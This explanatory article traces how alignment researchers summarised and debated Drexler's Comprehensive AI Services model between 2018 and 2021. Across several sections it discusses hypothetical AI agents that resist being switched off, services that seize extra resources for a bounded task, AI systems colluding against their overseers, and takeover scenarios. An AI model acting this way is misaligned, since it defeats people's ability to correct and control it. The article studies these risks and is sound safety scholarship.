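# How alignment researchers summarised and judged Comprehensive AI Services, 2018 to 2021

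## What the report claimed and when its readers met it

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how machine intelligence could become general without any one machine becoming a general-purpose agent. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed it at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. FHI published it in January 2019 as a 210-page technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). On this model, general intelligence arrives as a growing collection of AI systems that each do a particular job within set limits. Between them they can eventually do any job, and one of the jobs is building new systems for the collection. (The Center for AI Safety, which shares the abbreviation, has no connection with the model.)

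Most of the people who wrote about the model worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. They published on forums, in a newsletter and on personal blogs, and many had seen the argument before the report came out.

### The agent Drexler argued against

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, analysed the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By the time Drexler began writing, many people who worried about advanced AI roughly pictured one system improving itself until no person or institution could match it, then reshaping the world to suit its goals.

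Theorists usually modelled that system as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns every possible outcome o a utility U(o) and picks the action a for which the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes is largest, where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as though it maximised such a function, so researchers often call these agents "VNM-rational". The worry was that an agent with nearly any far-reaching goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and grows more capable. Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals, and they would lead even an agent with a harmless-sounding aim to resist anybody trying to switch it off.

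Drexler called the system in this picture an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, meaning a single, opaque system that can do any task, pursues goals in the wider world, and improves by modifying itself. He did not deny that people could build one, but he disputed the two usual reasons for expecting such agents: that self-improving AI would almost inevitably become one, and that AGI agents would be so uniquely useful that nobody could resist building them.

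Drexler also thought the rational-agent model owed more to human beings than its users noticed. It strips out human values and human limits, but it keeps the role that a mind plays in a person, deciding what to do next in pursuit of a goal. It also treats learning and competence as one thing, because people combine them, though software need not. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he already performs well. Machine learning developers routinely train a system, stop the training, and release a fixed piece of software that performs without learning anything further. A reinforcement learning system, one trained by rewarding good behaviour, gets no reward once it is in use. Drexler's point for safety was that a very competent system can also be stable.

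### Services, and the service that makes services

The report formally defines services loosely, as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler adds elsewhere that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A simple example is an image classifier, which receives a picture, returns a label and stops. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the bounded version as the definition in his LessWrong summary, Shah (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, and it became the usual one. The Alignment Forum's tag page, *AI Services (CAIS)*, repeats it almost word for word.

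A pile of such things does not look like general intelligence, since there will always be a task that nobody has built a service for. Drexler's answer is that building a service is itself a task. He breaks it into parts that AI could take over one by one:

- interpreting what a person is asking for, and asking for clarification
- suggesting designs, then developing and testing them
- monitoring the result in use and upgrading it

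Once AI systems can do all of this, they can develop a new service whenever someone requests something new, and the collection has no fixed limit on what it can do. Drexler identifies general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which belongs to the pool of services rather than to any one of them. Development services are themselves built by other development services, a regress he calls "loopy, not infinite".

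Drexler explains rapid progress the same way. If advances in AI will let us automate and speed up every human task, and the parts of AI research still done by people are human tasks, then advances in AI will let us automate and speed up AI research. Better research tools yield better algorithms, architectures and training methods, which go into the next generation of research tools. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, and Shah calls it "recursive technological improvement". It could be very fast, even though no system in the loop rewrites itself.

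Drexler could point to early examples of automated AI research. By 2017 researchers had used automated search to find better network architectures and training rules, though people still had to define the search space, and he expected that to continue for some time. The first part of his argument is hard to reject for anyone who thinks AI will eventually do everything people do, as most of his readers did. But it does not establish that automated research will stay divided among many systems. For that he relied on how research is done now. Chip design, benchmark construction and the development of training methods are loosely connected jobs, none of which requires universal competence, and he saw no benefit in having one agent do them all.

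Drexler compared the two pictures at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019). In the table below, "takeoff" is the field's term for the transition from ordinary to vastly superhuman AI.

| | AGI-agent models | AI-service models |
|---|---|---|
| Form the AI takes | Distinct agents | Networked services |
| Yardstick for an action | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
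| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
| Recursive improvement | An agent improving itself | Automated AI research |
| Takeoff | Abrupt and autonomous | Managed, possibly swift |
| Developers' experience | Without precedent | Long and incremental |

The slides also include the phrase "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", a warning that readers needed. Drexler forecasts that AI development will go on producing services, because it already does, and recommends that developers keep it that way, because services are easier to test, compare and check against one another. He thought it fortunate that the forecast and the advice agreed, but they are separate claims, and somebody could accept the advice while doubting the forecast.

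Drexler also saw risks in a world of AI services. He expected services to strengthen bad actors, make addictive and disruptive products easier to build, and lower the barriers to building AGI agents. He thought services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent without anybody intending it, and that this possibility needed further study. He hoped very capable services would arrive before anyone deliberately built AGI agents, because people could then use the services to prepare defences.

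### Translation as the worked example

Drexler's favourite illustration is machine translation. To translate well, a system needs much more than vocabulary and grammar. It needs some knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and some grasp of human motives to translate a novel. A developer who wanted the best possible translator would therefore give it as much knowledge of the world as possible. In the limit, it would have more knowledge than any human translator, and probably more than any human.

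The translation system uses that knowledge for a narrow task. Formally, it is a function from strings of characters to strings of characters. Its task ends when it has translated the text it was given, and keeping itself running or gathering resources would not help with that translation. Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation would sharpen the system's focus, because training for both quality and efficiency penalises any computation used for something else. Building the translator is also a bounded task, so the same reasoning applies to the system that builds it.

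Drexler drew on results that Google researchers published in 2016 about a translation system trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A version with no more parameters than the single-pair model could handle twelve language pairs at close to the quality of the best specialised models. In the system's internal representations, sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever their language, which Drexler took as a sign that the system had learned something about meaning itself. The training data, the objective and the limits on computing resources had defined the task well enough without a formal specification of translation.

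The translation example shows that a system can have broad knowledge without a long-term goal. But it is an easy case, because translation doesn't require the system to act in the world or plan over months, whereas many of the things people would want from a superhuman AI do. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warned that one use of broad understanding, unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations, could bring enormous risks.

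### How Drexler put the case in 2018

Drexler presented the argument publicly at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London before the report existed. In the transcript, Drexler (2018), *Reframing Superintelligence*, he mentions giving much the same presentation at OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI, and to the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also traces the project to conversations about AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write the ideas up. Drexler calls the delay "fairly serious procrastination".

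In the talk, he used a short series of questions to argue that AI systems come from research and development, and that they perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, he argued, so automating them leads to faster and faster improvement and eventually to comprehensive services. He said the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI. He wanted a new term because people who said "AGI" generally meant an agent.

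Questions took up most of the session, and alignment researchers would press several of them after publication. Somebody asked whether the model was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers train a whole system on the final objective without designing the parts separately. Drexler said yes. He regarded it as a way of producing services, but added that a money-maximising learner released on the internet without checks could do real harm.

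Another questioner asked when a service with higher-level goals becomes an agent. Drexler replied that nobody has a sharp definition, and that he would call a system an agent if it plans towards goals and interacts with the world. By that standard many services, including self-driving cars, are agents. He chose the military as a deliberately uncomfortable example. He thought AI systems might handle tactics at machine speed while the planning systems above them gave commanders a range of strategies to choose from. Strategy, he reasoned, unfolds slowly enough for people to decide, and those in charge would not want to give up their power.

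Drexler was less persuasive on whether one system that could learn and do everything might be more useful than many. He doubted that training a single system on everything was a coherent idea, and asked what the reward function would be for learning organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. A month after the report came out, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in web text on many subjects. GPT-2 at least partly answers his question, although a text predictor is hardly the goal-driven agent he was arguing against.

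When asked what frightened him, Drexler named propaganda, arms races, and instability as AI spread through economies and politics. He thought human decision-makers wielding AI deserved more attention than AI systems acting for themselves. He pointed out that an AI trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China, presumably on its first attempt. In the report's preface, he likewise wrote that what advanced AI systems might choose to do is a relatively tractable problem, and that the harder questions concern what humans choose to do with them.

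### Drafts, publication and responses

By then the argument had been circulating for nearly two years. Drexler wrote the report largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, as a series of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. He describes them in the preface as widely read, but Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, recalled in a comment under Shah's summary that the draft was going round "semi-privately". Dai had written three posts partly in answer to it without citing it, because he understood that Drexler did not want its existence known. The report's acknowledgements list nearly fifty people, including Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shah himself, so a large part of the field's leadership had at least discussed the ideas with Drexler.

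Because of this history, the report's forty sections overlap. Drexler admits to only a modest effort at making the terminology consistent across them, so his definition of a term such as "agent" may shift between documents written a year or more apart. Shah, who had read earlier drafts, thought the earlier chapters contained Drexler's core model and the later ones mostly answered particular objections or drew out particular implications.

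Responses to the published version began within days. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of new research, posted his summary on 8 January 2019. It appeared on LessWrong and its sister site for specialists, the Alignment Forum, and drew 77 comments. Drexler's views reached that discussion largely through Shah, who explained them as he understood them and, with permission, posted extracts from their emails. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had talked with Drexler over several months, posted Ngo (2019), *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, on his own blog on 12 January. He had written it before reading Shah's summary. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey responded in February.

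After that the pace slowed. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, OllieRodriguez (2019), in *[Link] Reframing Superintelligence* announced the report only on 26 April. Scott Alexander reviewed it on 27 August for the readers of his blog Slate Star Codex, many of whom had no professional interest in alignment, and an annual review of the alignment literature mentioned it in December. In 2020 Vojta Kovařík proposed AI services as a research paradigm, and on 21 May of that year Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing future suffering, published a bullet-point summary. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, includes both Alexander's review and Baumann's summary in its reading list. Shah returned to the report about two years after his summary. By then he had read it three or four times because he had found it so hard to understand.

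## The first summaries and their overall verdicts

Five readers restated Drexler's model at some length between 2017 and the summer of 2019. Some worked from his drafts and others from the published report, and they wrote about different chapters. They attributed noticeably different views to him on two central points: how far people stay involved in AI research and whether anybody eventually builds an AGI agent.

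### What each reader kept

Baumann wrote the earliest of the summaries in 2017 but published it after the others, as *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2020). He warned that these notes might not match Drexler's latest version. He covered the ten chapters he found most interesting and listed some stray points. Some of this material hardly features in the other summaries, such as Drexler's claim that people could stop several superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding against them.

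Baumann also included a ten-row table comparing evolved and engineered systems. An animal learns from its own experience, passes on knowledge by teaching and imitation, and has to stay alive, whereas developers can pool training data, copy code, and download a fresh instance of a system from a repository. Evolved creatures need to modify themselves, exist continuously and act in the wider world, all of which are optional for engineered systems. The table condenses Drexler's case against picturing AI as a mind. Pablo and Leo (2020), who edited the EA Forum's wiki entry on the model, list Baumann's notes as a clear summary of the 2019 report, although he wrote them before Drexler had finished it.

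Shah mainly covered the early chapters and said little about the later ones on concrete developments and strategy. He arranged his post around questions an alignment researcher would probably ask, such as whether a collection of superintelligent services would be just as dangerous as an AGI agent. He put his own disagreements in brackets to separate them from Drexler's views. He had only two, one about systems that keep learning or planning while in use and the other about the performance of integrated systems.

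Shah's entry in the Alignment Newsletter was much shorter. He copied three paragraphs from the post and told subscribers that he had "left out all of the implications and critiques". The paragraphs cover how AI systems are developed, what a service is, and a forecast of rapid progress through recursive technological improvement. Subscribers had to follow the link to learn how the collection of services becomes general, hence "comprehensive", and why Drexler thought services were safer than agents.

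Drexler had a hand in Ngo's version. Ngo had read most of the report, and he revised his summary after Drexler commented on early drafts, though he warned that he might still have misrepresented him. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* he reduced the model to four claims:

- Bounded services will come before any single AGI agent pursuing open-ended goals.
- Nothing in such a world will optimise extremely hard for its own goals. Services are specialised and focused on the job in hand, a system of rational agents need not behave like one agent, and demand for a unified AI will be low.
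- Early services could disrupt financial markets, speed up science and help to run companies.
- Safety researchers should study how systems of services behave in combination and advise developers as the technology changes. They should not treat safety as a problem to solve once.

Ngo gave a quarter of his summary to advice for researchers, a subject on which Shah had only a few sentences.

McCluskey's review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (Bayesian Investor, 2019), appeared on his blog on 30 January and on LessWrong in February. He covered more of the report than Shah did, citing sections from the sixth to the fortieth. He began with three claims that Drexler did not dispute: that an intelligence explosion might come fairly suddenly and fairly soon, that reliably giving an AI human values is hard, and that recursive self-improvement of the kind Bostrom described would be dangerous. He described the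 model's purpose more modestly than the other readers did. He said CAIS would lower the risk that the first sufficiently powerful AGI conquers the world, keep AI correctable somewhat beyond human level, and delay the need for a permanent solution until people have more intelligence to work with.

Scott Alexander wrote for the widest audience. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) he kept the translation example and added his own comparison. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Evolution had to fit every ability into one body, and likewise had to fit writing, invention and planning into one kind of mind that also has drives, but engineers don't have to combine abilities this way. The comparison makes Drexler's point about specialisation quickly, but it leaves out the process of AI research and development that, in the report,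 produces all the services.

### Where the summaries disagree about Drexler's view

That omission matters when Alexander discusses self-improvement. He wrote that services would not improve themselves, that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of any AI research service, and that automating all of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose to do first. Drexler believed nearly the opposite, since his whole model depends on automating AI research.

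The other readers were closer to the report, but they described the role of people in AI research differently. Shah wrote that basic AI research could keep improving without a human in the loop, so an intelligence explosion could still happen. Ngo wrote that people would usually stay in the loop. Baumann reported Drexler's claim that human oversight was compatible with recursive improvement and that competition would not eliminate it. These three accounts are consistent if people can supervise the direction of research without approving each step. Alexander's is not consistent with them, and anyone who knew the model only from his review would have thought it slower and tamer than it was.

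The summaries also differ on whether anyone will eventually build AGI agents. In Baumann's notes on the 2017 drafts, AGI is the default outcome unless people actively prevent it. Shah wrote that building an AGI might not be valuable and that the model "suggests that we will not have AGI agents". Ngo left the question open with the phrase "if we do so at all". According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler assumed that somebody would build one someday, "if only for the lulz", and hoped that by then people would have services strong enough to contain it.

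Most of what the four summaries say could reflect a single position, that if there is little practical incentive to build an AGI agent, most developers won't, but one reckless developer still might. The summaries would nevertheless lead readers to worry about different things. Shah's suggests that agents are a side issue, while Baumann's and Alexander's suggest that the world has to be ready for them. Drexler probably added to the confusion by mixing forecast and recommendation, because "we will not have AGI agents" can be a prediction or the result of following his advice.

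### What they concluded

In the newsletter, Shah wrote that he was glad FHI had finally published the report, which had informed his views for a long time, and that he would "broadly buy the general view put forward here", with "a few nitpicks" that readers could find in the post. One of these was a substantial disagreement, though nothing in the newsletter indicated this. Drexler argued that a single agent with every capability would not compete with a diverse set of services, and Shah responded in brackets, "I don't buy this". He expected services to come first, but he expected one integrated agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build it. On that view, CAIS describes a stage on the way to the agents that Drexler thought people could do without.

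About two years later, Shah stood by both of his bracketed objections but still ranked the report among the twenty best things the alignment field had produced. He often used its distinction between learning and competence. He now called the monolithic AGI that Drexler attacked "a bit of a strawman", though one worth arguing against, and suspected that he would disagree with many of the report's framings if he reread it.

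Baumann thought the ideas had "some merit" and liked seeing someone question the field's assumptions. He was less sure about the details, and he thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts often implied. He singled out only one claim for scepticism, that competition would leave people in charge of high-level strategy. A commenter under Shah's post shared the general worry about overconfidence, pointing to other possible futures such as emulated human brains and biologically enhanced people. Shah partly agreed. He considered CAIS more likely than any one of those alternatives, because it extends existing trends, but probably not more likely than all of them combined.

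Ngo thought these ideas were important and well worth engaging with, but he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He was "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought the model described the early steps towards AGI better than it described the period that worried him most. His original ending was more favourable to Drexler and recommended looking for ways to make CAIS more likely. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the more dangerous services would probably arrive before the protective ones. Ngo conceded that his analysis of this point had been shallow, retracted the recommendation, and wrote a more measured ending in which he valued the model most as a research agenda.

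The Bayesian Investor review is the only one of these with a numerical estimate. McCluskey was "around 50% confident" that CAIS plus a normal degree of vigilance by AI developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. This does not imply a 50% chance of catastrophe, since developers could take more than normal care. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure or say how likely he thought AI was to develop as Drexler described. He favoured the approach because he thought it resembled ordinary software development, so trying it would take little extra work and create few new risks.

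Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, promoted Shah's post to the site's curated section, which moderators use to bring posts to more readers. In his notice, he called the report one of the most interesting things written on AI alignment in the previous year, and Shah's post the best summary and commentary available. He found both helpful but disagreed with large parts of the report. He added that he was not working at research level himself and found it harder to judge how useful the report would be to people who were.

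Alexander reached no verdict. By the time he finished, the model seemed to him "kind of common sense", which bothered him because none of it had occurred to him when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. He wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether a mind that chooses what to read or whom to consult would eventually outperform one that doesn't. He also expected that there would eventually be pressure to build agents, and could not understand why Drexler disagreed. When he showed the review to a couple of people, they told him Bostrom was still right on the merits.

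| Reader | Date | Accepted | Doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann | Written 2017, posted 21 May 2020 | Some merit in the ideas, and value in questioning assumptions | Drexler's implied confidence; people keeping control of strategy |
| Shah | 8 January 2019 | "Broadly" the general view; services before AGI agents | Services matching an integrated agent once one exists |
| Ngo | 12 January 2019 | The importance of the ideas; services replacing people at most hard cognitive work first | Many of the conclusions |
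| Habryka | 2019, in his curation notice | The interest of the report and the quality of Shah's summary | Large parts of the report |
| McCluskey | 30 January 2019 | More reason for hope than in *Superintelligence*; around 50% confidence that CAIS and normal vigilance suffice | Whether services will be as fast and efficient as an agent |
| Alexander | 27 August 2019 | Most of the picture, as common sense | Whether agency will stay separate from intelligence; no conclusion either way |

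All of these readers had reservations about the model, but none rejected it. They mostly agreed that services plausibly described where AI was heading in the near term, but had more doubts about more powerful systems. They are a small, self-selected group, and the table omits anyone who gave up on the report or thought it not worth a reply.

### A report that was hard to read

Some readers probably gave up on the report. Scott Alexander complained politely on Slate Star Codex that beneath its highly structured outline, "all of its claims start sounding the same after a while". He had talked to Drexler about the ideas a few years earlier, and thought he had probably made a fool of himself because he understood them so poorly. Even after reading the report repeatedly, Shah was unsure he understood it. When Wei Dai asked in the comments whether he understood one part of the argument, Shah wrote,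 "I doubt I will ever be able to confidently answer yes to that question."

Dai asked where Drexler argued that AGI agents would be harder to build than services. Shah skimmed the table of contents and replied with a list of section numbers, warning that it might include the wrong sections and miss the right ones. Dai reported that most of them argued for something else. They spent much of the thread working out whether Drexler had made the argument at all, before they could discuss whether it was good. Shah eventually agreed that the case was not strong enough to persuade everyone. He also thought that Drexler had made it in different terms from those LessWrong readers normally used.

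McCluskey offered one account of the section on strategic planning, then reread the section and decided that Drexler's idea was more complicated. He suspected that Drexler was being deliberately vague about how many safeguards the planning services would have.

The report's last section caused a more basic disagreement, over Drexler's estimate of how the computing power of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second compares with that of the human brain. He took a narrow task and asked what fraction of each one's capacity it would use. The speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 needs around 10^9 operations a second, a millionth of the machine's capacity, while Drexler estimated that a person uses about a thousandth of the brain for the same job. The machine could therefore do 1,000 times as many such jobs at once as the brain. Allowing for uncertainty across several tasks, he settled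 on a factor of about ten or more.

A commenter pointed other readers to this section but was unsure of their own reading of it, and a later commenter replied that Drexler meant the opposite. McCluskey understood the same pages to mean that existing supercomputers had "about human-level" computing power. Shah's post focused on the early chapters, so it could not settle the question.

The EA Forum's editors still praised his post as a very clear summary, and other readers were grateful, including one who thanked him on behalf of people who didn't want to read 200 pages. Clear summaries show that the ideas can be put plainly, but the summarisers were clear partly because they decided what Drexler meant, and not all of their interpretations agreed.

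LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess posts at least a year after publication. In the *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts. On the Alignment Forum, Shah's post received two nominations and two reviews. One reviewer thought Drexler had made concrete some intuitions that many people already relied on. The reviewer didn't consider those intuitions a very good model of AGI, but thought the framing had still moved the discussion forward. They were especially grateful for the thread between Dai and Shah, which they described as necessary for understanding the model properly. Shah, reviewing his own post, said he trusted that he had summarised the report better when he wrote the post than he could now. LessWrong later reprinted the post in the modularity volume of a four-volume set of more than fifty essays from 2019.

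In *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, TJ and Rose published a sequence of posts in 2022, based mostly on thinking from 2020 and 2021, which they hoped would make CAIS easier to understand. Drexler returned to his report in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), where he condensed its abstract and briefly summarised each section he considered relevant. He thought the abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

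In the mid-2020s Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former FHI researcher who had been reading Drexler for more than a decade, wrote *How and why to read Drexler on AI* for people who found Drexler frustrating. He called the writing abstract and dense, and warned that it often challenges the concepts readers bring to it. He said readers commonly fail either because they stop taking the text in or because they reduce an argument to a simpler claim that is obviously wrong and then dismiss it. He advised reading a whole article quickly for the general picture, then returning to individual paragraphs. He had once hoped that other people would translate Drexler for different audiences, but he had come to think that readers needed to work the ideas out again for themselves, as a mathematician masters a proof by being able to rederive it.

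His guide is mainly about Drexler's newer essays, but commenters also brought up the 2019 discussion of CAIS. One person who had taken part in it complained that Drexler left important questions unaddressed and ignored them when other people raised them. That is a little unfair, since Drexler commented on Ngo's drafts and answered Shah by email, though Shah relayed those answers in his own thread. Other commenters found one of the recent essays unreadable and suspected that an AI had written much of it, and Cotton-Barratt stopped recommending it as a starting point. These complaints suggest that tidier editing of the 2019 report would have solved only some of the problem.

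### The comparison with nanotechnology

Ngo and McCluskey both found the model easier to understand in light of Drexler's earlier career. He had originally described nanotechnology in terms of tiny machines that could copy themselves. Replication makes such machines powerful, because if every machine copies itself each round, one becomes more than a trillion after forty rounds. It also makes them frightening, because they could escape control and consume everything around them, a scenario known as "grey goo".

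Drexler later recommended a safer design, the nanofactory, in which no single machine can reproduce itself but the factory as a whole can make parts for better nanofactories. Ngo offered this history as useful context and saw clear parallels between the nanotechnology and AI ideas. McCluskey made the comparison in full on Bayesian Investor, writing that Drexler took the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement much as he had taken it out of self-replication. A self-improving agent corresponds to the replicator, and the collection of AI services to the factory. In both safer designs, each advance still helps produce the next, but no individual part contains the whole process, so a part that escapes cannot continue it alone.

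McCluskey noted that the incentives were much less clear for AI than for nanotechnology. A developer of nanotechnology would clearly prefer the factory, because it is safer and has few disadvantages. With AI, nobody knew whether a unified agent would offer something that services could not. Drexler's nanotechnology shows that a dangerous loop can sometimes be spread across many parts with few disadvantages. Shah, Ngo and Drexler disagreed about whether the disadvantages would also be small for AI.

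McCluskey also thought that Drexler's background had shaped his view of AI, and that Yudkowsky's view, in which one person might save or destroy the world, followed a pattern from science fiction. He did not think this showed who was right, but it suggested to him that marginally relevant considerations were influencing people on all sides.

Drexler's history with nanotechnology could also count against him. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Cotton-Barratt's guide cited an assessment of forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995 for the following thirty years. Drexler came last, having predicted complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a large share of the economy in space by 2026. The commenter asked why anybody should trust his expectations about AI. Cotton-Barratt answered that Drexler was better at reasoning about the shape of future technologies than at predicting when they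 would arrive, and that he was recommending the essays to prompt thought, not asking anyone to defer to Drexler.

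## What counts as a service

Drexler's forecast depends on what "service" means, and his readers had trouble saying which systems the word covered. He formally defined a service as any task that a system performs for a client. By that definition, a program that runs a company for its shareholders provides a service, however open-ended its instructions.

Shah's summary made bounded results, resources and time part of the definition of a service, which leaves open whether the most useful AI systems will be services. On the looser definition, somebody has to show that services have limits. Drexler thought they did, writing that essentially all practical tasks either have natural limits of scope and duration or could have them. Readers who started from Shah's version could easily miss that this was a large empirical claim.

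Drexler also listed the limits differently when he discussed how developers describe objectives, including a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and the side effects it may have. Shah's three clauses leave out side effects, which matter a great deal for a system that gives advice on a large scale.

### Five systems against the definition

| System | Bounded results? | Bounded resources? | Bounded time? |
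|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One label per picture | One pass through a fixed network | A fraction of a second |
| Episodic reinforcement learner | Reward from one episode | Whatever it can reach during the episode | As long as the episode lasts |
| Factory robot | One weld or one part | Its own arm and power supply | Each job ends, but the robot works for years |
| Assistant that remembers its user | Each answer, but perhaps not the relationship | A growing record of the user | Each request ends, but the record persists |
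| Strategic planner | One plan, with effects of any size | Limited for the planning, not for the plan | Planning ends, but the plan may run for decades |

McCluskey considered a trained classifier easy to analyse because it has no goals beyond outputting numbers for its latest input. He thought a network still in training was only slightly harder, since each training step just applies a fixed procedure to improve the network.

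One commenter asked Shah whether the service that creates other services could have a bounded task, since it would apparently need to be generally intelligent. Shah answered that any one service could have deep and broad knowledge, but none could do every task. For example, the service-creating service could not edit genomes itself and would have to create a new service that learned how.

An episodic reinforcement learner trains in separate episodes, such as single games, and aims for reward within the current one. Shah counted these systems as services. But longer episodes give them a looser time limit. Ngo thought that a system in charge of carrying out complex plans would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, and a twenty-year episode would hardly limit it.

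Shah's own reservation was about what such a system does after training. Drexler had stressed that developers can stop a system's learning before they release it, but Shah objected that safety researchers usually worry about systems that learn or plan while in use. Some developers train systems specifically to pick up new tasks quickly. Even an ordinary learner might plan if it could use an external memory, and short training episodes alone would not show how far ahead it could plan.

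Ngo asked Shah about a service that finds it could seize extra resources to help with its bounded task. Ngo argued that leaving them alone would be irrational by the service's own utility function, while taking them seems unsafe and hardly fits the phrase "bounded resources". Shah agreed that the service would take them, but hoped that there would be no way to seize a lot of resources and put them to use before time ran out.

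Drexler knew about this problem. He recalls Marvin Minsky saying, in about 1990, that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. That plan is useless in a game with a two-hour clock, but it makes sense without a deadline. Developers therefore have to limit resources themselves, through the kind of efficiency penalty that Drexler described for translation.

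A commenter called ESRogs doubted that a game-playing system would behave as Minsky feared. He argued that if developers simply kept training AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, on Go, it could probably become vastly better than any human without ever trying to get more computing power from the outside world. He thought the important question was how much less bounded a task could be before a system started trying to do so.

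Another commenter, avturchin, objected that CAIS ignored robotics, which would produce agents anyway. Shah replied that services can be agents, if "agent" only means a system that takes actions in the real world. He said factory robots "definitely look like a service", as would robots trained by deep reinforcement learning, because they carry out particular learned behaviours. But a robot that works for years meets the bounded-time condition only if each weld counts as a separate job.

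A digital assistant's work is harder to divide into separate tasks, because what it learns from one request affects how it handles the next. McCluskey could not decide where Siri and Alexa belonged. Their designers had some incentive to give them long-term goals, so that they would adapt better to each customer. He could imagine such an assistant either fitting the CAIS model or behaving much more like an agent. Drexler's report includes a more worrying example, the Chinese-language chatbot XiaoIce. Each of its replies is bounded, but its training objectives included building supportive emotional relationships and making conversations as long as possible, which sets no limit on their length.

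### Narrow goals, broad goals and memory

McCluskey thought the real distinction was between narrow and broad goals. He gave two clear examples: software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its prior state has a narrow goal, while a general-purpose agent designed to maximise a company's stock price has a broad one.

The first example is easy to classify because the software returns to its prior state after each job. Nothing carries over, so it cannot work towards anything that takes longer than one job. McCluskey saw that memory complicates this. A translation program that stores a customer's preferred spellings is harmless, but an assistant that stores whatever keeps its user talking could use that record to pursue a long-term goal. Neither returns to its prior state, so distinguishing them requires examining what the memory is for.

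He was dissatisfied with the available descriptions of the distinction and wanted better names for the two kinds of goal, but he had "a strong intuition" that machine learning developers could explain it to one another well enough to agree on the cases that mattered. He gave no argument for this, and his own uncertainty about Siri and Alexa counts against it. He wanted a clear line because, if developers found that they had to give systems broad goals to compete, AI experts could treat that as a fire alarm.

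Terminology added to the confusion, because Shah and McCluskey both described services as having a "bounded utility function". In mathematics, a utility function U is bounded if there is some number M such that |U(o)| ≤ M for every outcome o. An agent with a bounded utility function can still want more of something without limit. For example, if an agent's utility is 1 − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of paperclips in the universe, its utility never reaches 1, so the function is bounded, but the agent always prefers more paperclips.

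ESRogs asked whether McCluskey's "bounded utility function" was limited in its range (the values it can take) or its domain (the things it assigns values to). McCluskey said he did not mean the range, and that "domain" was possibly right but less informative than he would have liked. He meant that the function covers only certain parts of space and time, the specific outputs of a specific process, and he conceded that the name was not ideal. Shah, in his exchange with Ngo, said he meant a limit on time.

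Shah's limit restricts when an outcome can count, while McCluskey's restricts which outcomes count. Neither restricts the means that a system may use. Minsky's chess machine has a narrow goal in McCluskey's sense, since the goal concerns only one game, but the rest of the planet would still be useful for achieving it.

### Whether "AGI" is the clearer term

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo credited the model with making people specify the tasks they expected AGI to do. But he worried that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of "service", which made sense for the AI of 2019 but might not for much more powerful technology. He thought something should count as a service only if it performed a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the combination would be dangerous in all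 the usual ways.

Dai argued that "AGI" was a clearer term than "service". He took "AGI" to mean something that approximates an expected utility maximiser, which he considered a fairly small and compact category. He said "service" covered everything from image classifiers to strategic planners, advice givers and AI researchers, with no clear line between the more advanced examples and AGI.

Ngo did not accept Dai's definition. He used "AGI" for a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and thought it was an open empirical question whether the first such system would resemble a utility maximiser. Shah noticed that CAIS would be a form of AGI on Ngo's definition, whereas Drexler usually contrasted the two. A later commenter recalled Drexler saying in conversation that CAIS was a form of AGI, but not an agent-like one. So some of the disagreement was about whether "AGI" described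 what a system can do or how it chooses what to do.

Shah agreed with Dai that the "AGI agent" Drexler was arguing against was, roughly, an approximate expected utility maximiser. But he pointed out that the definition is empty if we take it literally, because any behaviour maximises some expected utility. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which the system does exactly what it does and 0 to every other history. The system maximises this function perfectly, so even a rock meets the definition.

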